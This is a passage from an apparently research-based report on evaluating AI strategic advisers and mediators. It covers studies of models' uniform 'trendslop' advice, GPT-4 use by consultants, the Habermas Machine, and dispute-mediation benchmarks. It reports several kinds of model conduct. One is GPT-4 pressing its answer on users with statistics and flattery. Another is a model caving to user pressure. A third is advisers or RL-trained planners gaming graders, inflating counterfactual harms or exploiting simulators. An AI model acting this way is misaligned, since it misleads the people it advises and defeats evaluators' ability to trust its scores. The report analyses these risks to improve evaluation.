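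In the examples so far, inaction causes no loss. Suppose instead that inaction would let a rival gain ground, for an average loss of 3. The gamble that loses 1.1 on average is then the better choice, and a grader who penalizes the adviser for the gamble's loss is wrong. If the average loss from inaction would be only 0.5, the grader is right. The grader can't observe the loss from inaction once the government has taken the gamble, so the score depends on an estimate.

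Random assignment gives the most reliable estimate of a decision's effect. A company can try two pricing strategies in randomly chosen regions and compare the results without relying on anyone's opinion of either. Governments can do this for some domestic programmes, but not for decisions such as whether to issue an ultimatum. They can compare similar past cases, but, as in the peacekeeping example, leaders' reasons for choosing as they did may also have affected the results. When neither method is enough, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise or build a model of it. An AI trained on those estimates can learn to persuade the judge or exploit the model's errors, as it could with any other simulator.

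The adviser can also influence the estimate of what would have happened if the government had not followed its advice. If it describes inaction as disastrous, almost any result of its own recommendation will look good by comparison. A developer can reduce this influence by getting the estimate before the government acts, from someone who has not seen the advice. The developer can also require the adviser to forecast the results of every option at that time. Only the forecasts for the chosen option can be checked, but an adviser that regularly exaggerates the dangers of options that governments choose is probably exaggerating the dangers of those they reject.

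## How good language models' strategic advice has proved when tested

Since researchers can't simply mark strategic advice right or wrong, they have checked whether a model's advice changes with the client's situation, had experts grade it, or tracked the revenue and profits of businesses that received it. The main experiments with people used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so they may understate what current models can do. The largest test of consistency is more recent and includes GPT-5.

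### The same strategy for every company

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had leading models choose between opposing strategies on seven common business questions. One was whether a company should sell something distinctive (differentiation) or compete with a standard product (commoditization). Another was whether it should use technology to support its workers or replace them. The models mostly chose differentiation, supporting workers, and long-term over short-term strategies, whatever the company's circumstances.

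The study covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg's Fortune article *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026). Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often didn't change the models' preference, and adding details about the company had limited effect. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options, a hybrid strategy that Romasanta and colleagues warn against because it lacks focus.

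This looks like hollow judgment. A memo can discuss a company's products and customers throughout and still have the same conclusion as a memo for any other company. A client who reads only one memo can't tell that its conclusion is generic.

But uniform advice can be right more often than varied advice, so variety doesn't prove good judgment. Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 60 of 100 companies. An adviser who recommends it to all of them is right 60 times. An adviser who recommends it to 60 companies picked at random, and advises the other 40 against it, is right only 52 times on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

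A better test is to change a fact that ought to reverse the recommendation. For example, advice to put long-term growth first is probably bad for a company with six months of cash left. Adding context had little effect on the models' advice. If the added details should have changed it, this is stronger evidence against the models than the uniformity of their advice.

In *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, a 2025 conference paper from Samsung Electronics, Choi wrote six scenarios based on Tesla's history and gave them to language models both anonymously and with the company named. The models chose technology leadership too often, and their choices shifted when the name appeared. Some shift is reasonable, because a name carries information about a company. But the shift may also reflect memorized facts about what Tesla did and how it turned out, which would be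 the same kind of leak that spoils forecasting questions about the past.

Models also tend to recommend AI, a fashionable choice that benefits their makers. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they do so in several fields, even when the question never mentions AI. Every model tested put AI among its top five recommendations more than half the time, usually near the top of the list. The effect was stronger in proprietary models than in open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

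*A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) provides the best evidence that context can matter. The five models it tested changed their answers about sustainable business substantially when the prompt told them to play an employee of a company with a particular culture. But such a prompt more or less tells the model which viewpoint to adopt. A model could follow it well and still fail to work out from a company's accounts and customers what that company needs.

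### Where the leaning comes from

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' uniform advice to the text they were trained on. According to Rogelberg, they argue that internet text, social media and news present "augmentation" as progressive and "commoditization" as outdated, and that the models pick up those associations. If that is the whole explanation, the uniform advice is not a case of Goodhart's law, because no reward produced it. Models from different companies give similar advice, which fits this explanation because those companies probably train on much of the same text.

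Other results suggest that later training contributes too. In the study of corporate responsibility, Claude's answers strongly opposed the idea that a company's first duty is to its shareholders, while LLaMA's and DeepSeek's supported it. Developers reward different answers, which could explain this, but so could differences in the text the models were first trained on. If raters slightly prefer fashionable advice, RLHF could also turn a mild leaning toward it into a near-constant one, just as it can with agreement.

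A developer could separate the two causes by asking a model the same seven questions before and after RLHF. Better graders would help if the reward caused the leaning, but if the model learned it from text, it would persist unless the new reward penalized it.

### Military and policy decisions

Some tests judge government decisions by standards that don't depend on results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) benchmarks language models' military decisions for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. A plan that deliberately targets civilians is unlawful whether or not it wins the battle, so an evaluator can fail it without knowing the outcome. A plan that passes such a test is permissible but may still be poor strategy.

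*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* also reviews earlier work that found bias in how models treat territorial borders and geopolitics. It cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which showed that choices in a model's design can change strategic outcomes. A ministry that switched model suppliers might therefore get a different recommendation from the same facts.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reviews tests of language models' strategic and economic decisions and lists several recurring faults, including too much cooperation, inconsistent attitudes to risk, and poor prediction of opponents' moves. In the most recent of these tests, from 2026, frontier models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt them, respond to competitors, or find a position distinct from their rivals'. A reader can judge coherence from a single memo, but these weaknesses appear only when conditions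 change or a rival reacts, as rivals always do in diplomacy.

Models tend to recommend differentiation, but their difficulty with distinct positions also makes that advice less useful. If five competitors ask the same model how to stand out and all follow the same suggestion, none of them will stand out.

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes the best-known experiment on AI and professional advice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. They released the results in September 2023 and published the journal article in March 2026.

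Consultants who used GPT-4 on tasks about developing and launching a product completed 12.2 percent more subtasks and worked roughly 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 percent higher. The half who had done worse on an initial assessment improved by 31 percent, compared with 11 percent for the stronger half. Some of the increase in ratings may come from graders favoring fluent text, but that can't explain the extra speed.

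GPT-4 also reduced the consultants' diversity of thought by 41 percent, according to Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023). Each client might receive a better idea than before, but a firm that wanted a wide range of ideas to choose from would be worse off.

Another task came closer to strategic advice. As MIT Sloan describes it, consultants used financial data and interview comments to write a memo of 500 to 750 words telling a chief executive which of three brands to invest in. Graders marked whether the recommendation was correct. The spreadsheet alone was misleading. GPT-4 handled the numbers properly but missed the clue in the interviews that corrected them.

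Consultants without AI answered correctly 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for those with GPT-4 and 60 percent for those who also had the prompt overview. The overview may have made people trust the model more, but the gap between the two AI groups could also be chance. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly among the conditions and the two kinds of task, each figure comes from about 126 people. The gap between the two AI groups is then a little under two standard errors, and the gap between consultants without AI and those with only GPT-4 is about 2.7.

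The researchers built the case around a subtle clue, so it shows how much wrong advice can harm professionals but not how often a model gives wrong advice in ordinary consulting. A newer model might well find the clue.

### Checking the model by arguing with it

Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues separately studied what happened when consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation. They logged 4,339 prompts from work on what appears to be the same brand case. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that 72 consultants tried to check the model's answers. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which probably counts everyone in the study.

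When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant pressed further, the answers became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, GPT-4 used a wider mix of tactics, such as admitting an error but describing it as minor, or suggesting that the consultant had failed to supply the data.

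Naveed and Fain saw the reverse in their tests of GPT-5.4-mini, which often abandoned correct answers when a simulated user kept pushing. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't conflict. Either way, a model's response to a challenge may be weak evidence of whether it is right. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and defends its answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the answer is correct. After hearing the defence, the user should still think the answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, even though the argument for it is now longer and includes more figures.

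Neither Walsh nor Stackpole reports how often consultants changed their minds. The lower accuracy in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment could mean that GPT-4 persuaded consultants to change their minds, but many may instead have accepted its answer without checking it.

The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model, which is a fair criticism. He also doubts that the case has a correct answer. That objection is weaker if this is the same case, because consultants who had only the documents chose the answer that the graders considered correct 84.5 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among three brands.

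The researchers recommend that professionals check facts outside the chat and that companies use a second model to criticize the first one's output. Checking outside the chat seems safer, since a second model may miss the same clue.

### Profits of small businesses in Kenya

The most direct evidence on results comes from Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés, and randomly gave about half of them free use of a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp. The adviser answered each question with three to five practical suggestions.

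The other owners received a business guide, but only one person in the study mentioned using it. The experiment therefore compares AI advice with almost no advice and can't show how GPT-4 compares with a human mentor.

Otis and colleagues surveyed all the owners three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began. They combined reported revenue and profit into one index. They had committed in advance to comparing owners who started above the median with those who started below it.

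| Owners | Effect on the index (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Rough change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | no clear change |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The loss among weaker businesses is statistically clearer than the gain among stronger ones, whose interval just includes zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later journal version, reports that the weaker businesses lost nearly 10 percent and that the stronger ones may have gained over 15 percent.

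Weaker and stronger owners asked the adviser about similar things and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an owner's group from the adviser's answers, and it did no better than guessing. But the two groups put different advice into practice. Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the adviser reported discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners reported more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming equipment in an internet café.

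An expert who graded only the adviser's answers would therefore have had little reason to expect the adviser to help one group and harm the other. In this experiment, the value of the advice depended heavily on which suggestions clients chose, and the adviser left that choice to them.

A company that tracked only usage would have had no better warning and would have thought the adviser was serving both groups equally well. Among owners who had the adviser, 88 percent of the weaker group and 84 percent of the stronger group asked it at least one question, and the typical number of messages was about the same (9 and 8.5).

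Otis and colleagues don't report a satisfaction score in their main results, but their surveys offer a rough substitute. They asked owners what they had changed in their businesses, without mentioning the adviser. Access to the adviser raised by 10.8 percentage points the share of stronger owners who described working with it, learning from it or thanking it. Among weaker owners the rise was 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So appreciation roughly tracked benefit. That is encouraging, but these owners had already had time to see how the changes worked out, and Liang and colleagues' shoppers also gave much more informative ratings once they knew the outcome.

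MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes the losses to poor judgment, which left weaker owners unable to filter out generic or misleading advice. This is plausible, but the experiment sorted owners by past revenue and profit, and those with less money may have been unable to afford the more specific changes. The analysis of which advice owners chose was also exploratory, unlike the comparison of the two groups' results.

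This is the opposite of the pattern in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' product tasks, where weaker consultants gained most. Otis and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how much people had to choose for themselves. The consultants had a set task, and the advice was mostly useful for it. The Kenyan owners, whose position is closer to a minister's, had to decide which problems to raise and then which of about two dozen suggestions to follow.

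Two months is also a short time over which to measure results. Advertising costs money at once but may bring in customers later, so some of the measured losses could shrink or reverse over a longer period. The gains could also shrink or reverse.

Researchers also know surprisingly little about the results of human strategic advice, so it is hard to say what standard a model should meet. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) describe their work on Belgian companies as the first systematic and comprehensive empirical study of management and strategy consulting. Using tax records of transactions between businesses from 2002 to 2023, they found that both the most and the least profitable firms tend to hire consultants. Simply comparing clients with other firms would therefore mix the effect of the advice with the reasons for seeking it.

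## How an AI mediator is trained to win participants' endorsement

A mediator has at least two clients who disagree, whereas a strategic adviser usually has one, so a text that pleases only one party may be useless. The quickest way to score the text is to measure endorsement, by asking each participant whether they agree with it. Google DeepMind built a mediator, the Habermas Machine, around this measure and tested it on thousands of people. Developers have evaluated newer dispute-mediation systems on several other measures but have rarely used those measures for training.

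### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system acts as a caucus mediator, dealing with each participant privately, and the participants never talk to one another.

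In hour-long sessions, groups of about five people in the UK discussed three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants spent five minutes writing their opinions on each question, in 65 words on average. A language model drafted 16 candidate group statements from these opinions. A smaller reward model took one participant's opinion and a candidate statement as input and estimated how much that person would agree with the statement. These estimates gave a predicted ranking of the 16 candidates for each participant, and a voting rule combined the rankings to pick a winner.

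The system ran this procedure several times to give the group a choice of statements. The explainer *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the paper's supplementary materials, gives the number as four. The participants ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule determined which one went back to the group. Each person wrote a private criticism of it, and the system used these criticisms to draft and select new statements. The participants then ranked the revised statements and chose between the best original and the best revision.

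In the explainer's example, a group discussed compulsory voting. The winning first statement mostly opposed it and made a proposal that no participant had suggested, that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout. The system can therefore win agreement by adding a new proposal as well as by summarizing what people wrote.

### Combining the rankings

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. Suppose three of the 16 candidates are nearly identical versions of a compromise, and three of the five people each rank a different version first. The other two people rank a fourth statement first. If only first choices counted, the fourth statement would win with two votes, although three people prefer every version of the compromise to it. In pairwise comparisons, each version beats the fourth statement by three to two, so one of them wins. If the comparisons go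 in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory.

The system's forerunner combined preferences differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, gave each person a predicted agreement score u for each candidate and chose the candidate with the highest group welfare,

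W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)),

where n is the number of people and α sets how much weight the least satisfied people get. With α at 0, W is the average score. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group.

The rule for combining participants' predicted scores can change which statement wins. Suppose five people's predicted scores are 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 for statement A, and 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 for statement B. B has the higher average (4.6 against 4.0) and the higher minimum. But three of the five prefer A, so A wins under the Schulze method, which ignores how strongly people feel. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, supports ignoring this because averaging assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

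Such sharp conflicts between rules may be rare in practice. Bakker and colleagues compared several values of α and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the strongest dissenter.

### What the system maximizes

The drafting model is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it on earlier statements that participants had rated highly for quality, meaning how well argued a statement was, whether or not the rater agreed with it. They collected the training data from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

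The reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, learned from the participants' rankings of how far they agreed with each statement. The researchers converted the rankings into pairs and fitted

P(person ranks A above B) = σ(r(A, o) − r(B, o)),

where o is the person's written opinion, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The system therefore returns whichever of its 16 drafts would win an election if everyone voted as the reward model predicts. The calculation contains no term for whether the statement is true or workable, or whether the group will still accept it a month later.

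The researchers selected the best of 16 drafts instead of using reinforcement learning to push the drafting model towards high scores, which limits how hard the system optimizes the reward model's predictions. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 16 would lie about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000 in the earlier example. Participants also vote on the finished statements, so they can reject a text that the reward model has overrated, but they can't correct for their own tendency to approve of the wrong things.

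According to the later essay, even this small amount of selection, made through a simulated election, accounted for most of the gain in endorsement. The essay bases this on tests that removed one component at a time. In the 2022 system, by contrast, fine-tuning on good statements raised agreement more than three times as much as selection did.

The specialized training data also mattered. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2024, predicted the participants' rankings better than chance but worse than the small reward model. A current general model might close that gap.

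A system trained this way could get high ratings for well-written statements that represent no one in particular. Bakker and colleagues tested for this by secretly leaving some participants' opinions out of the model's input. Those participants' agreement ratings were about half a point lower on a seven-point scale than those of people whose opinions were included, while their quality ratings were not significantly different. The statements therefore depended on the group's own opinions, but Bakker and colleagues said they did not know exactly why people preferred them. They also worried that people with a more confident or authoritative style might have more influence over the result.

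### Against human mediators

In the 2022 study, participants preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another participant 65 percent of the time. This was an easy test, because the participants had not written their opinions to win over a group.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a harder test. They recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to be the mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing good group statements and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, so they had the same goal as the machine. The other participants then compared one statement from their human mediator with one from the machine, without a round of criticism.

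Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The estimate was 57.5 percent, with an interval from 53.5 to 61.4, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and groups. The machine's advantage is probably real but modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, and longer statements got better ratings, but the machine still had higher endorsement ratings after an adjustment for length. It finished in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

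Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements. They rated the machine's as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary also lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but in the detailed results the ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing.

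The round of criticism improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To check whether they liked the later text only because they had put more work into it, the researchers had 245 more people write criticisms and then rank revisions from two versions of the system, one that had seen the criticisms and one that had not. These participants preferred the revisions that used their criticisms.

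### Shifts of opinion and the minority's weight

Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured group agreement as the share who agreed with a position minus the share who disagreed, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average in the main experiments. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such switch in every five groups. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

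Reading other people's views was not enough to produce this change, since group agreement stayed the same when 372 people rated one another's opinions without a mediator. Similar convergence occurred in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the change came from the mediated process and may not need an AI.

To measure how much weight the minority got, Tessler and colleagues used software that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line between the "yes" and "no" positions on each question and calculated where each opinion and group statement fell along it. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The criticisms therefore gave the minority slightly more weight than its share of the group.

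Participants' own views more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. A statement can therefore give extra weight to dissenters even as some of them adopt the majority view. The method for estimating a text's position is approximate. Its estimates for people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions they gave in the survey.

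### The citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from a website for paid online tasks. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. It selected 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

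Endorsement was about as high as before, and group agreement rose again. Because everyone had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60 to 75 percent for reducing the prison population and from 39 to 51 percent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

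If a mediator's statements consistently favoured one side, they could produce shared shifts like these. The researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many members moved to it, but the test covered only about 125 group discussions and could have missed a modest effect. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that normally inform such meetings, and the Habermas Machine does not check facts. Misinformed participants may therefore endorse an inaccurate statement.

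### Disputes with something at stake

Participants in DeepMind's experiments gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, but each party to a dispute over money or blame can lose by agreeing. Researchers have tried several ways to score mediators in such disputes.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a mediator between a buyer and a seller. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared eight leading models on simulated conflicts based on real ones. *ProMediate* (2025) covers simulated negotiations among several parties. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) and *ProMediConv* (2026) cover legal disputes.

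| Work | Who the parties are | Measure of success | Use of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | People | Participants' rankings and endorsement | Training and evaluation |
| Hale and Gratch | A person and a model | Settlement, joint gain, emotion | Evaluation only |
| Yun and colleagues | Models | Consensus, scored by a model | Evaluation only |
| *ProMediate* | Models | Consensus over time and mediation skill | Evaluation only |
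| *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | Models | Acceptance of the proposal, satisfaction | Evaluation only |
| *ProMediConv* | Models | State of the mediation, scored by a model | Training by reinforcement learning |

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a customer, played by GPT-4o, who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted about each other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had another online worker as mediator, and some had none. The AI mediator received written instructions but no training for the task. The human mediators could earn a bonus based on the parties' joint gain.

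Settlement is the simplest measure. The parties walked away without settling in 47.3 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0 percent with a human mediator and 54.2 percent with none. These differences could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 47.3 and 58.0 percent, the researchers would have needed about 340 disputes with each type of mediator. They had 55 with the AI and 50 with a human.

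Joint gain measures how good the deal was for both sides together, with walking away counted as zero. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues. The buyer's points were fixed at 57 for a refund, 16 for removing the seller's review and 14 for keeping the buyer's own. On average, sellers gave 39 points to refusing the refund, 30 to removing the buyer's review and 16 to keeping their own. Leaving apologies aside, a full refund with both reviews removed earns the buyer 73 points and the seller 30, for a total of 103. Refusing the refund and keeping both reviews earns them 14 and 55, for a total of 69. Joint gain is therefore higher for the first deal, although the seller does better under the second.

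The AI mediator's advantage in joint gain over the human mediators grew when the parties had more to trade, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The AI may have had the advantage because it suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators.

The clearest effect was on emotion. The sellers' negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before the AI's messages to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly with the human mediators. GPT-4.1 scored the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's on anger but hardly at all on fear. Calmer disputes are also not always better, and Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express their feelings.

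*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares each party privately before they negotiate. Its two studies compared how well the system and a human mediator prepared people for a conflict between roommates.

Yun and colleagues' benchmark measures movement towards agreement even when the parties don't settle. A model rates agreement on each topic, and the researchers convert the average to a scale from 0 to 1. They then calculate

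consensus gain = 100 × (S_med − S_unmed) / (1 − S_unmed),

where S_med is the final score with the mediator and S_unmed is the score without one. If the parties reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with help, the gain is 33, meaning that the mediator closed a third of the gap. The best of the eight models managed about that. The benchmark's 40 basic scenarios are deliberately hard, because the researchers kept only conflicts that ended in impasse in all three of their test runs without a mediator.

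The model's agreement scores correlated at 0.82 with human experts' scores, more than twice the figure for *ProMediate*'s method, in which a model rates every topic at every turn. However, the experts were judging how far simulated parties had agreed, so the correlation doesn't show that real parties would have agreed. DeepSeek-V3.2 also both played the parties and scored their agreement. These mediators had to infer what each party wanted, whereas Hale and Gratch's could see both sides' points, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

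In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, a model playing each party accepts or rejects the final proposal and then rates its satisfaction. The instructions define high satisfaction as having stated one's position clearly and received a positive response from the mediator and the other side, so a party could report high satisfaction and still reject the proposal.

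*ProMediConv* goes furthest in training on its measure of success. Its planner, a small language model, chooses what the mediator should do next. Other models play the parties, and after each exchange a judge model answers a multiple-choice question about how far the mediation has progressed. The system asks the judge several times, converts the answers to numbers and uses them as the reward for reinforcement learning. Each dispute is limited to 20 turns.

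No person takes part in this training loop. Participants in the Habermas Machine's sessions could vote down a bad statement, but here the planner only has to move simulated parties to a point that the judge rates as progress. It could therefore learn to exploit errors in the simulation, as could a strategic adviser trained against a simulated rival.

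## What agreement rates leave out of mediation quality

Any mediator scored on endorsement or settlement gets a better score when more people say yes, but people can say yes for reasons that have little to do with good mediation. The text may be too vague to object to, or one side may lack the means to hold out. Most of the evidence on what agreement rates miss comes from courts and peace talks, because researchers have followed the results of human mediation for months and sometimes decades.

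### Raising agreement without better mediation

The easiest way to raise an agreement rate is to write a vaguer statement. Suppose five residents disagree about traffic on their high street, and the council is choosing among full closure to cars, closure on Saturdays, one-way traffic and no change. All five endorse the statement that the street should be "safe, pleasant and open to everyone". Only three endorse a six-month trial of Saturday closures. The vague statement has the higher agreement rate, 100 percent against 60, but it fits all four plans, so it doesn't help the council choose. The specific one rules out three plans and shows that a majority would support the fourth.

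Whether a mediator gains from vagueness depends on how it counts votes. The Habermas Machine compares people's rankings, so the Saturday trial beats the vague statement three to two if all three of its supporters prefer it. If one of them ranks the vague statement first to avoid upsetting the neighbours, the vague statement wins three to two. A system that maximizes the share of people who endorse a text would choose the vague statement either way.

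A text that everyone endorses can still be useful. All five residents might accept a statement that they all want fewer accidents, that three favour Saturday closures and that two fear losing customers. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues count a clear account of a group's disagreements as a form of common ground, because it gives the next discussion an agenda.

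The incentive to write vague statements grows with group size. If each person independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a specific clause, five people will all accept it 59 percent of the time, but a hundred people will all accept it only 0.003 percent of the time. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements". They suggest finding agreement among tables of about ten people, then among groups of tables, so that participants can inspect the text at each level. Nobody has yet shown that this keeps the text specific.

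A mediator can also raise the agreement rate by concentrating on easy issues. Suppose a ceasefire negotiation has nine procedural topics and one about who controls a city. Settling the nine gives 90 percent agreement, but the fighting may continue over the city. Scores that average over topics, such as Yun and colleagues' consensus score, can be inflated this way. A court programme that chooses its own cases can similarly raise its agreement rate by mediating only disputes that were already close to settling.

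A mediator can also raise the agreement rate by pressing the weaker side. A tenant who would lose another day's pay by coming back for a trial may accept a repayment plan she can't afford. A mediator who wants a signature will do better by pressing her than by pressing the landlord, who can wait. Joint gain, the sum of the two sides' points, doesn't show who gave way.

The parties can also agree at the expense of someone who isn't there. Two farms might settle a dispute over a river by both taking more water, which benefits them but leaves less for a village downstream. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberation can affect far more people than take part in it. They argue that AI mediation could reduce this problem by letting many more people take part, but that helps only if the people affected, like the villagers, are included.

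Finally, a mediator can get signatures on terms that the parties won't keep. This is the hardest method to detect at the time of signing, because a promise that will fail in a year looks the same as one that will last.

### Settlements that last

Suppose mediator A settles 80 of every 100 disputes and 32 of those settlements last, while mediator B settles only 60 but 42 of them last.

| Mediator | Settled | Still settled later | Collapsed | Never settled |
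|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 32 | 48 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 42 | 18 | 40 |

A has the higher settlement rate, but B resolves ten more disputes. A also leaves 48 broken agreements, and a broken agreement may be worse than none if the parties gave something up to get it.

A lower survival rate doesn't by itself show that a mediator did worse. The disputes that only A could settle were probably the hardest, so those agreements were likely to be fragile. Suppose A had reached B's 60 agreements plus 20 more that all collapsed. Then 42 of A's 80 agreements would have lasted, or 52.5 percent, and the two mediators would have resolved the same number of disputes. A's actual rate is well below that, so in this example B must have achieved some lasting settlements that A did not.

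Settlement rates are also much easier to measure than the share of disputes that end in a lasting agreement. By the usual statistical conventions, an evaluator needs about 80 disputes per mediator to detect the difference between settlement rates of 80 and 60 percent, and can count the settlements the same day. To detect the difference between lasting-agreement rates of 32 and 42 percent, the evaluator needs about 360 disputes per mediator and has to wait to see which agreements hold.

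In international mediation, getting an agreement signed may conflict with making it last. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, tested this idea on international crises between 1918 and 2001. He argues that mediation helps the parties find and accept a settlement in the short run but can create artificial incentives to sign. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may prove less durable than one they would have reached without help.

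Suppose a government expects renewed war to be worth 50 to it after costs, and a draft treaty is worth 42. A powerful mediator promises aid worth 10 for as long as it stays involved, so peace is worth 52 and the government signs. When the aid ends, peace is worth 42 again and the government has a reason to go back to war, but the mediation still counts as a success in the agreement rate.

Beardsley develops the argument in a later book, *The mediation dilemma*, using two data sets and historical cases that include mediation by Henry Kissinger and Jimmy Carter. He accepts that mediation has a strong record of reducing hostilities, but says it often leaves a fragile peace because the parties have made concessions they can't sustain.

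Mediated agreements may fail more often because mediators are called into the crises most likely to flare up again, even if mediation itself does no harm. Some may also be agreements that the parties could never have reached alone. Beardsley makes a stronger claim, which compares a mediated agreement with the one the same parties would have made without a mediator. Researchers can only estimate that comparison because nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. His argument is a good reason to check whether peace agreements last, but weaker evidence that mediation causes them to fail.

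A language model can't offer aid or threaten sanctions, so it can't create these incentives directly. It could have a similar effect by persuading a party that the other side is very likely to comply. The party would sign, but it would lose its reason for signing if it then saw that the other side wasn't complying.

*It ain't over 'til it's over*, from the mediation organization HD Centre, describes the related criticism that mediators focus on "getting a deal and getting out" and leave others to carry out the agreement. It examines whether mediators should also help after the signing. Paying or training mediators according to whether the parties sign gives them no incentive to help afterward.

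### What court mediators did, and what happened later

The most detailed evidence on particular techniques comes from two studies of court mediation in Maryland. Researchers examined how the mediators' actions related to the parties' views on the day of mediation and to outcomes months later.

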